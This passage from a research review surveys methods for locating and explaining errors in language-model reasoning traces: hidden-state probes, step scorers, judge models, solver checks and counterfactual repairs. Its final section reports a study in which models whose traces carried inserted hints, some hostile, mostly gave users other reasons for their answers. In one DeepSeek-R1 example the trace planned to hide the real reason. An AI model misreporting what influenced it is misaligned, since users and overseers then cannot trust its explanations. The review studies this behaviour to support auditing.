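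Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, instead measure how far the hidden state moves between steps. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, the hidden state moved almost the same distance from the first step to the second in correct traces (170.1) as in incorrect ones (169.8). Between the last step and the answer, it moved farther in correct traces (115.0) than in incorrect ones (101.6).

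A probe using these late movements predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of up to 0.87, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for probes using early steps. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, so trace length doesn't explain most of the late signal. Question difficulty might explain some of it, because the model wrote only one trace per question. The probe's performance also depended on the type of problem and the format of the trace. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, and to 0.60 on GSM8K when the prompt didn't tell the model how to lay out its steps.

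### Can these signals correct errors?

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a simpler task, adding three-digit numbers. Their probes could read the correct sum from the hidden states even when the model wrote a wrong one. In a case like S2, this would mean reading an 8 from the hidden states as the model writes 9. The hidden states also contain information about the two numbers being added, so the probes may have done part of the addition themselves.

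They also trained probes that detected wrong sums with over 90% accuracy. When they asked the model to redo the flagged steps in GSM8K problems that required only addition, its accuracy improved and it rarely changed a correct result to a wrong one. Redoing one sum is much easier than revising a whole solution, which may be why this worked when self-correction failed for Yuan and colleagues.

**Choosing the next step.** *ReProbe* (2025) describes using step scores either to rate each finished trace, for example by its lowest-scoring step, or to compare possible next steps while the model is still writing. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) take the second approach in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained their probe on pairs of true and false next steps that followed the same question and earlier steps, so the probe couldn't rely on difficulty to tell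 them apart.

The probe reads the activity of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers average its estimate with the model's own probability for the step:

score = 0.5 × probe confidence + 0.5 × average token probability

Suppose the model gives a false step an average token probability of 0.90 and a true one 0.70, while the probe gives the false step 0.30 and the true one 0.80. The false step then scores 0.60 and the true one 0.75, so the method continues from the true step. The method can therefore avoid an error that the model would usually make, as long as a true step is among the candidates.

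Across five sets of questions, this search raised the average accuracy of LLaMA2-7B from 49.6% to 53.3%. A majority vote reached 52.7%. The same search reached 51.6% when it used the model's own evaluations instead of the probe's scores, so the probe itself probably contributed a small gain. Choosing the next step at random did much worse, but this comparison removed the token probabilities as well as the probe. Also having the model revise low-confidence steps raised average accuracy only slightly, to 53.7%.

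Sun, Dong and colleagues used their probe to decide when the model should keep reasoning. Most of the probe's benefit came from leaving the traces it did not flag unchanged. Adding "Wait, let me double check" before every answer lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 30.5 percentage points, while adding it only to the 12% of traces that the probe flagged lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The best prompt of this kind, which started another step, raised accuracy by 0.9 points when used on flagged traces. It corrected 26 of 90 wrong answers but made 14 correct ones wrong.

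They had more success with a method that repeatedly adjusts the hidden states. From correct traces, they calculated the average state before each step. They then compared the model's current state with that average:

deviation at step j = distance between the current state and the average correct state at step j

When the deviation, or its running total, passed a threshold, they moved the state toward the average correct state. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but hardly changed on those with five or fewer. The percentages suggest groups of 171 and 65 problems, which would make the gains 13 and 5 problems. Testing adjustments of the same size in random directions would help show whether the gains came from moving toward the average correct state.

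These gains contradict the claim that internal signals can't help fix errors, but many of them don't show that the signals play a part in causing errors. Choosing a better step or redoing a flagged one only requires a signal that predicts errors. To test for a causal role, researchers have to change the hidden states themselves, as in the two CRV corrections, the adjustments toward correct traces, and Phan and colleagues' use of a critique vector to change how well models found errors. Those results suggest that some internal representations affect whether a model makes or catches an error. They may not be the ones that Yuan and colleagues' probe detected, because a probe finds the direction that best separates right traces from wrong ones, and the model's computation may not depend on that direction.

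## Can people or other checkers find the wrong step?

Strong checkers often find the wrong step, but both people and models are better at telling whether a solution contains an error than at locating it. This affects every method described so far, because researchers can test a confidence score or a probe only against labels that mark which steps are wrong. These labels come from people, process reward models (models trained to score steps), general-purpose language models acting as judges, or solvers (programs that check formal logic).

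These checkers can disagree even about the pencil trace:

| Checker | S2: 20 − 12 = 9 | S3: half of 9 is 4.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Person marking only the first error | Wrong | No verdict |
| Person who also fails steps that rest on an error | Wrong | Wrong |
| Scorer trained to predict a right final answer | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Judge shown one step at a time | Wrong | Correct |
| Solver that takes earlier steps as premises | Wrong | Correct |

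### Labels made by people

Most benchmarks treat human labels as the standard, but these are slow to produce. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert work to label the 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify*, or about 16 minutes per step. The steps came from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for proofs. The experts had the official solutions to compare with, and reviewers went over their labels three times.

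Experts can still disagree about where an error is. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists looked for the first false step in traces that contained the model's own mistakes, not planted ones. Pairs of physicists agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step, or 64.3% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. These figures seem to come from just 18 traces. Still, a detector that matches one physicist's choice of step less than half the time may do as well as a second physicist.

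### Trained step scorers

The first widely used process reward models learned from human labels such as those in PRM800K. Math-Shepherd (2024) avoided the cost of human labeling by having a model continue from each step many times and using the fraction of continuations that reached the correct answer as the step's label. In the pencil trace, S1 would get 0.92 and S2 0.06.

Such a label measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is true. It gives a high score to a false step that the model usually repairs and a low score to a true step in a problem the model can't solve. Pandit and colleagues make the same criticism of process reward models in general. These labels are also a poor test of answer confidence, because both are calculated by counting the final answers that continuations reach.

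Newer scorers write an analysis before giving a verdict. The scorer in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also reads the steps after the one it is scoring, along with its own verdicts on earlier steps. Later steps help because an apparent mistake may turn out to be a useful detour. Including the later steps reduced the share of cases in which the scorer flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

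Researchers still use ProcessBench to compare scorers. Its main measure is

F1 = 2 × E × C ÷ (E + C)

where E is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the first wrong step, and C is the share of correct solutions that it passes. A checker that passes everything has a C of 1 but an E of 0, so its F1 is 0. The table shows some of the scores in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, out of 100.

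| Checker | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained on success rates | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 61.9 |
| GPRM with 14 billion parameters | 75.8 |
| o1-mini as a judge | 87.9 |

GPRM found the first error in 62% to 73% of flawed solutions, depending on the problem set. It did better than GPT-4o but much worse than o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. The comparison includes no newer proprietary model, so it doesn't show how well today's leading models would do.

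Automatic labels haven't replaced human ones. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the best overall scorer was trained with additional large-scale step labels.

Scores on ProcessBench also don't carry over to harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error in *Hard2Verify*. On the same *Hard2Verify* task, GPT-5 scored 69.7 and GPT-4.1 scored 21.3. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. A stricter standard may explain part of the drop, since *Hard2Verify* also counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake or lacks enough justification. GPT-5 scored 89.5 when its verdicts only had to show whether a solution contained an error, so, like the physicists, it had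 difficulty locating the error.

A scorer can also estimate how reliable its own score is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a model that outputs both a score, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the score is more reliable:

adjusted score = μ − 0.5 × √(μ × (1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

If μ is 0.8, the adjusted score is 0.70 when κ is 3 and 0.75 when κ is 15, so a step that looks correct gets less credit when the scorer's confidence is low.

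### Can language models find reasoning errors?

In 2024, Tyen and colleagues reported that language models could correct a mistake when told where it was but struggled to find it themselves. Their benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, asks for the first wrong step in traces from five simple tasks. The finding is out of date for reasoning models. Von Recum and colleagues reran the benchmark in February 2026, with these results:

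| First error located | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing nested brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

The two Qwen3 models are closely related, so comparing them gives some idea of what reasoning at length adds. It helped greatly with finding errors in word sorting, but hardly at all with finding them in arithmetic or object tracking. Two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did worse than GPT-4 on both logical deduction and word sorting. Even o3 missed more than a third of the word-sorting errors.

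A judge's performance can also depend heavily on its prompt. Chen and colleagues labelled 13 long traces sentence by sentence and asked GPT-5 to find the errors using two prompts. GPT-5 found 65.8% of the wrong sentences with one prompt and 4.1% with the other, which they had adapted from a prompt for judging longer sections.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Checking only the final answer can miss a large decline in the quality of a trace. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on solutions to medical exam questions written by a stronger DeepSeek model. They took one trace per question from both the original and the distilled model and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and a single step, and told it to ignore tone and consider only the facts.

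| | Original | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 traces | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Wrong steps, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Wrong steps where both models answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Wrong steps, estimated from a clinician's review | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The distilled model gave better answers and was better calibrated, but more of its steps were wrong. Keeping only traces with correct answers, as developers often do when they collect training data, would not have removed the problem. For 123 of the 159 questions that the vote newly got right, the original model already had the right option in second place. Training could move that option into first place without making the medical claims around it more accurate.

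The direction of the change is more reliable than the error rates. With the same instructions, the three judge models put the original model's rate between 9.7% and 30.6%, although the two smaller judges were run on fewer questions and often gave no verdict. Chance-corrected agreement between those two was only 0.434. But every judge found more errors in the distilled traces, and so did the clinician, who reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

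Showing the judge the correct answer could also have biased it against steps that considered other diagnoses. For a similar reason, *AudioProcessBench* forbids labellers to work backward from the known answer. When Jiang and colleagues hid the answer from the judge on 500 questions, the error rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%.

The result doesn't apply to all distillation. On school science questions, the error rate barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.6%. On the medical questions, the weaker Mistral-7B improved both its answers and its steps. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer puts few limits on a long explanation and the student model can imitate an expert's style but lacks the expert's knowledge.

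### Translating steps into logic

A solver gives the same verdict every time on the same formula, unlike a judge model. But a model first has to translate the step into that formula. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as the model writes it:

1. The model writes the step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background knowledge, and a conclusion.
2. GPT-4o-mini translates these into SMT-LIB, a formal language that solvers can read.
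3. The solver, Z3, assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If this is impossible, the conclusion follows.
4. If the step scores too low, the model receives a description of the problem and writes the step again.

Suppose Alex is a zumpus, every zumpus is a yumpus, and the step concludes that Alex is a yumpus. Z3 adds "Alex is not a yumpus", finds that the three statements can't all be true, and verifies the step. The score combines this check with one on the premises:

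score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises have a proper source, the background knowledge is acceptable and the statements don't contradict one another, and 0 otherwise. The last condition is needed because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if Z3 refutes it or the translation is still malformed after several attempts, and between 0 and 1 if Z3 can't decide. The model must rewrite steps that score below 0.8. If the rewrites also fail, the search keeps the highest-scoring version, so a bad step can remain in the trace.

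Hu and colleagues tested the method on seven models and eight reasoning benchmarks, and results improved in 133 of 168 comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini, the average share of unverified steps fell from 37% to 19%, and accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. For Llama 3.1 8B, unverified steps fell from 42% to 19%, but accuracy rose by less than two points.

Sometimes more steps passed verification but fewer answers were correct. On LogiQA, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, while its accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Faulty translation may be one reason. If the translator drops a "not" or turns "some" into "all", Z3 gives a correct result for the wrong claim, and that result doesn't reveal the mistake. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the premises were acceptable, so it could miss its own errors.

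An answer can be right even when its reasoning is labeled "unverified". On a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered without writing any steps, so all of its reasoning counted as unverified, yet 88% of its answers were right.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on traces where the model had corrected a step after the solver rejected it. This raised Llama's accuracy to 68%, but about 43% of the steps it wrote without the solver's help were still unverified, much the same as before training.

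Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, combines the Z3 solver with a fact-checker that searches the web. The solver flags a step if it relies on any unstated assumption, and the fact-checker flags a claim if its sources conflict or it finds none. The tool caught 80.1% of the wrong sentences in their 13 traces, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5 with the better prompt. However, only 30.6% of the tool's flags were correct, compared with 43.2% of GPT-5's. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a user can dismiss a flag more easily than search a long trace for an error the tool missed.

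### Checkers compared with confidence scores

| What the auditor wants to find | Confidence scores | Outside checkers |
|---|---|---|
| An unlucky slip | Resampling usually finds it | Usually find it if the step is easy to check |
| A mistake the model always makes | Usually miss it | Can find it if they have better information |
| A guess with no support | Can find it if the model shows doubt | Can find it if evidence is available |
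| A step that changed the answer | Answer confidence can show this | Labels of right and wrong don't show this |

In the medical audit, hedged steps were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps in both models, so hedging helped rank the steps within each model. But the measured level of hedging hardly changed after distillation, from 0.40 to 0.42, while the share of wrong steps rose by 20 points. An auditor who looked only at hedging would have missed the increase in errors. A probe had an AUROC of about 0.82 in both models, but it relied partly on the position and surface features of each step.

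Confidence can be more useful where a guess enters the trace. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 recalled a baseball statistic, adding "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps. A solver would accept a later step that followed from the statistic, but that remark marked the statistic as a guess, with no outside source needed.

Judge models did poorly when researchers asked them to estimate how much each step changed the answer, so they don't fill the gap in the last row. Stepwise Confidence Attribution falls between the two approaches because its confidence scores depend on knowing which traces reached the right answer.

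### Labels that give themselves away

A checker can score well on a benchmark without checking the reasoning if other cues in the data reveal the error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such cues in three benchmarks for identifying the step or agent that caused an AI agent's failure. The logs include actions as well as reasoning, so the results apply only indirectly to ordinary reasoning traces.

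Each agent run in the Who&When Pro benchmark contains a planted error. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately, so it couldn't compare a step with what came before. It used only the agent's reasoning text and found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% of the errors in the first system.

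In the first system, an even simpler rule, picking the last step with any reasoning, found the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%). In those runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the error because the later steps contained only actions.

Xu and Gao then fine-tuned judges on these labels, and the judges located 99.7% to 100% of the errors. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, because they had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. The same addition lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, by at most 9 points.

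The classifier's success is less conclusive. Some steps may state a mistake so plainly that a careful reader could recognize it without the rest of the run, but the classifier may instead have detected traces of the planting process. Xu and Gao's tests can't separate these two explanations.

Their second benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural errors. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each located 82 of 163, but their strengths were very different:

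| Errors located | Planted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The tie depended on the benchmark's mixture of errors, two-thirds of which were planted. Different subject areas may explain part of the gap, since every coding error was planted. In the third benchmark, Aegis, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. On a measure that gives credit only for naming the exact set of faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

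Planted errors are also common in the data for step scorers. Zhang and colleagues trained GPRM partly on them, and it also did well on PRMBench, a benchmark of correct solutions into which a model inserted mistakes. Nobody has shown that GPRM relies on similar cues, but its results on ProcessBench are better evidence that it can find a model's own mistakes, because the errors there are natural.

### How well do people locate errors?

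People can be very good at finding a planted error in a short trace. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, facts or logic. The solutions averaged about four steps, and some contained one planted error. The table shows four of the formats.

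| Format | Errors located | False alarms on correct traces | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A plan, then a solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then a solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors. The differences are uncertain because the groups were small (21 correct judgments out of 22 would give 95.5%). The formats also didn't all cover the same problems. For factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problems and template formats, so the plain format's location rate comes entirely from arithmetic and logic problems.

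These traces were also much easier to check than those an auditor usually faces. The physicists, who examined naturally occurring errors in their own field, often disagreed about exactly which step was wrong. Before building ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to examine a flawed trace, and several complained that it was too long or that they couldn't connect its conclusions to its premises.

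ReasonDiag is designed to address this by drawing the connections between steps and marking how errors spread. Sixteen people who tried it rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors, but the study didn't compare how many errors they found with and without it. Such ratings can mislead. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study most often chose the smaller-problems format as the best for locating errors, but that format produced the most false alarms.

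## What can an audit say about the cause of an error?

An audit can often show that a particular step led to the wrong answer, but it seldom shows why the model wrote that step. "The cause" of an error might refer to either finding, or to one of two others. The table lists a question for each of the four meanings, with the answers for S2 of the pencil trace, "20 − 12 = 9".

| Question | How to find out | Answer for S2 |
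|---|---|---|
| Where is the first false statement? | Check each step | S2 |
| Which step changed the odds? | Continue many times from before and after each step | S2, which raised the chance of answering 4.50 from 0.05 to 0.90 |
| Would correcting it fix the answer? | Change the 9 to an 8 and let the model continue | Almost always |
| Why did the model write it? | Change the prompt, the training or the hidden states | Unknown |

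The first three answers agree here, but in a longer trace the first false statement may not affect the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examined 24 physics traces that had a right answer and at least one error. In eight, the model had abandoned or corrected the faulty reasoning. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip that didn't affect the conclusion. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer.

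### Why did the model write 9?

Resampling answers a small part of the fourth question. It shows that the model had only a 0.05 chance of writing this 9, so the 9 was an unlucky draw.

The 0.05 still has to be explained. The model may be unreliable at subtractions that require borrowing, it may have read the 12 as an 11, or the £3 price may have interfered, since 3 × 3 is 9. All three explanations fit the trace and the jump in the answer trajectory. Changing the 9 to an 8 would also fix the answer in each case, so neither resampling nor editing this step can tell them apart.

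### Two errors that each suffice

Suppose a shop ships a parcel free if it weighs under 2 kg and costs over £20. The parcel weighs 1.8 kg and costs £22, but the model wrongly calculates 2.3 kg and £18, and concludes that shipping isn't free. If the auditor corrects only one of these values, the other still rules out free shipping. Testing one step at a time would therefore suggest that neither error caused the wrong conclusion.

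The "but-for" test asks whether an outcome would have happened without a given event. A standard problem for this test arises when two events occur and either alone would have been enough. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest when one match would be enough to start the fire. Neither arsonist is a but-for cause of the fire, but the paper counts each as an actual cause.

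A definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) sets out, handles such cases. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the events would change the outcome, if necessary while holding some other facts as they actually were.
3. No smaller set of these events would do.

By this definition, the cause is the two parcel errors together. To find such causes, an auditor has to correct steps in pairs as well as one at a time, and a trace with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs.

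The result also depends on whether the auditor keeps the later text or has the model rewrite it. If the auditor corrects the weight and the model rewrites the rest, the model may get the price right this time, and the weight error will look like the only cause. If the auditor corrects the weight but keeps the original line about the price, the weight error will look harmless.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a related problem called preemption, in which a second cause would have produced the outcome if the first hadn't. A hint in the prompt can be this second cause. Suppose a trace uses a false step to argue for the answer that the hint suggests. If the auditor corrects the step, the model may still give the same answer because of the hint. The auditor would have to remove the hint as well to see the effect of the step.

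### Two errors that cancel

Suppose that after "20 − 12 = 9" the model writes "half of 9 is 4" and answers 4. Both statements are false, but the answer is right. If the auditor corrects only the second statement, the answer becomes 4.50, so removing an error makes the answer wrong. The second error also has a large positive advantage, because the chance of answering 4 was 0.06 before it and might be 0.95 after it.

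This cancellation may not be a coincidence. The model may have halved the correct 8 without writing it down, which would be a silent repair. To check, the auditor could change every 20 to 26 but leave the written 9 alone. An answer of 7, which is half of 14, would suggest that the model is redoing the subtraction rather than using the written 9.

The physics traces rarely reached a right answer through an invalid argument. This happened twice, once on a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the parameters of a model of the instrument. The trace gave no valid argument that one of the parameters would fall, but the answer was right because the mute's added mass does lower it.

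### When no single step is to blame

The second question has no single answer when an error comes from gradual drift, which Du and colleagues found in most of a small thinking model's wrong responses. Suppose ten steps each raise the chance of a wrong answer by 0.08, taking it from 0.05 to 0.85. Replacing the sixth step with a neutral one and redrawing the later steps lowers the chance to about 0.45. Doing the same at the second step lowers it to about 0.13. Although the two steps did equal harm, the earlier replacement lowers the chance further because it discards more of the drift.

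Some methods would still name one step. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, define the root cause of a failed trace as follows:

root cause = the earliest step that has some replacement after which newly sampled steps reach the right answer

That is the first step in the drifting trace and S1 in the pencil trace, although S1 is true. If the auditor rewords S1 as "4 pencils cost £12" and redraws the rest of the trace, the model answers 4 about 92% of the time.

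Their search procedure would probably do better than their definition here. It finds a successful trace for the same question and has a language model map which steps depend on which. It then works back from the correct answer to a point that both traces share, and tests the steps where the failed trace departs from the successful one. In the pencil example, the traces share S1, so the search would start with S2.

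### Would another attempt have worked anyway?

A correction may seem to work because the model got a second chance. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, face this problem when they score each step of an AI agent's failed run. A language model proposes K small corrections to the step, with K set to 3, and the method works out what would happen next in each case:

Causal Responsibility Score of step i = max over k = 1 to K of [1 if the run succeeds with correction k, otherwise 0]

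A step gets a score of 1 if at least one of three attempts succeeds. If the agent would succeed 20% of the time by continuing again from that point, even a harmless step would get a score of 1 with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. The formula doesn't subtract this baseline.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The rate was 52.4% for grade-school mathematics, 41.2% for programming, 44.5% for medical searches and 21.9% for hard web searches. For the two kinds of search, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. After checking 30 repairs from each kind of search by hand, Bonagiri and colleagues lowered the rates to 38.4% for medical searches and 19.9% for hard web searches.

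The structured format in which the agent had to write its mathematics may have caused many of the failures that CausalFlow traced to particular steps. The format lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0% before any repairs, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

*InT* includes the missing baseline. Qwen3-4B-Instruct compared its own failed solutions with written reference solutions, identified the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. The researchers then had the model continue from several points in solutions to 334 olympiad-level problems, each of which it had failed 128 times.

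| Continue from | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| The replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |

The wrong step hardly changed the model's chance of failing, because the model was already almost certain to fail before it wrote that step. Replacing the step still helped. The second and third questions therefore have different answers here, and an audit based only on resampling would have missed a step worth correcting.

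The reported 22-fold gain may be too large. With the 32 continuations per problem stated in the paper, solving 29 problems even once each would give a success rate of at least 0.27%, not the reported 0.071%. If the figure of 32 is correct, the gain was at most about sixfold. In a larger set of 4,048 hard problems, replacing the first wrong step led to at least one right answer on only 1,076.

### How much of the answer is in the correction?

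A correction can also work by giving the model new information. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote its replacement steps without the reference solution, the success rate fell from 1.56% to 0.17%, and the number of problems solved fell from 80 to 47. Most of the gain therefore depended on the reference solution, even though the researchers had discarded replacements that contained the final answer.

CausalFlow's repair prompts also included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer made little difference in mathematics and slightly improved the programming results. On hard web searches, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points from only 21.9%, so almost all of those repairs may have depended on having the answer in the prompt.

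Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, compared six changes that gave the models increasing amounts of help. Two models with 8 billion parameters reasoned about English sentences and translated them into seven languages, and GPT-5.2 flagged errors in the reasoning. One model took a chick's "down" to be *plumilla*, a pen nib, and used that word in its Spanish translation. The table shows how often each change resolved the flagged error in German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

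| Change to the trace | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hedge to the faulty step | 0–6% | 41–60% |
| Remove the step | 3–7% | 47–61% |
| Add a note describing the error | 21–32% | 64–82% |
| Add notes on all the errors | 23–38% | 60–82% |
| Remove the step and reason again from there | 50–62% | 52–70% |
| Write a new trace with the correct translation in view | 72–84% | 84–89% |

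Small edits to the trace had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B's translations. One likely reason is that the faulty step and the faulty translation had a common cause. A model that doesn't know the right word for a chick's down will choose the wrong one with or without the faulty step. Finding the same error in the trace and the output isn't enough to show that the faulty step caused the faulty translation.

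Ministral's results are harder to explain, because a hedge doesn't supply the right word. The researchers put each edited trace into the prompt and turned off the model's own reasoning, so the test shows how the model uses a trace it is given rather than how it used its own. That change alone might have removed some errors. Replaying the unedited traces and counting how many errors disappeared would show how much of the effect came from the edits.

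Bilingual annotators confirmed 93.1% of the flagged errors they checked for Urdu but only 50.0% for Spanish, so some flagged errors weren't errors. The check for resolved errors may also have missed real improvements. When Qwen3-8B was given a new reasoning trace based on the correct translation, it resolved only one of 399 Urdu errors, yet an automatic score of its translation quality rose more than in any other test.

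### New errors after a correction

Fixing the flagged error doesn't always improve the result. When Ministral removed a faulty step and reasoned again, the quality score fell by 0.07 to 0.16 in all five languages in the table, even though most of the flagged errors were gone. The new reasoning must have introduced other problems.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tracked the effects of corrections for longer. They replayed hospital and teaching cases to medical AI systems, which made decisions at successive checkpoints using only the evidence available by then. At a system's first serious error, the researchers split the case into branches with different feedback. In one branch they told the system only to reconsider, and in another they explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians rated what happened next for 150 errors.

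| | Told to reconsider | Given a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and next decision acceptable | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated safety problem within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The content of the correction mattered far more than the rejection. But new safety problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after a correction (95% interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of corrected cases had a resolved error, an acceptable next decision and no new safety problem within two checkpoints.

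Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date. This has some support, since claims not backed by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a correction, compared with 13% after an instruction to reconsider. But most of the new problems were of other kinds, and the explanation may not apply to a mathematics trace, where no new evidence arrives from outside. Clinicians also don't agree closely on what counts as harmful. In a pilot with ten annotators, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.16.

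### Does confidence show what kind of error it was?

If different kinds of error had different confidence patterns, an auditor could use them as clues to the cause. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to answer a question correctly, both before and after they answered it. Two annotators then sorted 200 wrong answers into three types:

- **Knowledge gap:** the model lacked the information or hedged between options.
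- **Hallucinated knowledge:** the model confidently made up a fact or misused a theorem.
- **Reasoning failure:** the logic was wrong, but the model hadn't made anything up.

The change in confidence from before answering to after did not reliably distinguish the three types of error (p = 0.366, so differences this large would be common by chance). However, average confidence was highest for hallucinated knowledge (0.84 before answering and 0.76 after), lower for knowledge gaps and lowest for reasoning failures.

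The definitions may have produced part of this difference, because an answer counted as hallucinated knowledge partly for sounding confident and as a knowledge gap partly for hedging. The type of question could matter too, since trivia questions probably produce more made-up facts and logic puzzles more reasoning failures. Confidence was already high before the models wrote the hallucinated answers, so their reasoning can't have caused it. The study took only two confidence readings per answer, so it can't show whether confidence at individual steps would separate the types of error.

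### Can the model say what influenced it?

Asking the model for the cause is unreliable even when the cause is in its own trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a hint into the trace that told the model to leave out an item it almost always included, such as Einstein. Some hints gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Others gave a hostile reason, that he was human and the model hated humans. They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

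| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item still listed, no hint | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item still listed, plausible hint | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Item still listed, hostile hint | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Gave the plausible hint as the reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Gave the hostile hint as the reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The hints clearly changed the answers, but the models usually gave other reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because an explanation counted only if it repeated the hint's reason and presented it as the model's own. The researchers also say they asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 responses with a hint, including those that still listed the item and so had no omission to explain.

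In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, the model's explanation for leaving out an item depended on where the hint to do so appeared. When the hint was in the user's message, the model cited the user's request. When the same hint was in the trace, the model treated the decision as its own and gave the user an unrelated reason. In one example, its trace included a plan to hide the real reason. But the system prompt in these examples described the model's thinking as private, which may have encouraged it to withhold the reason.

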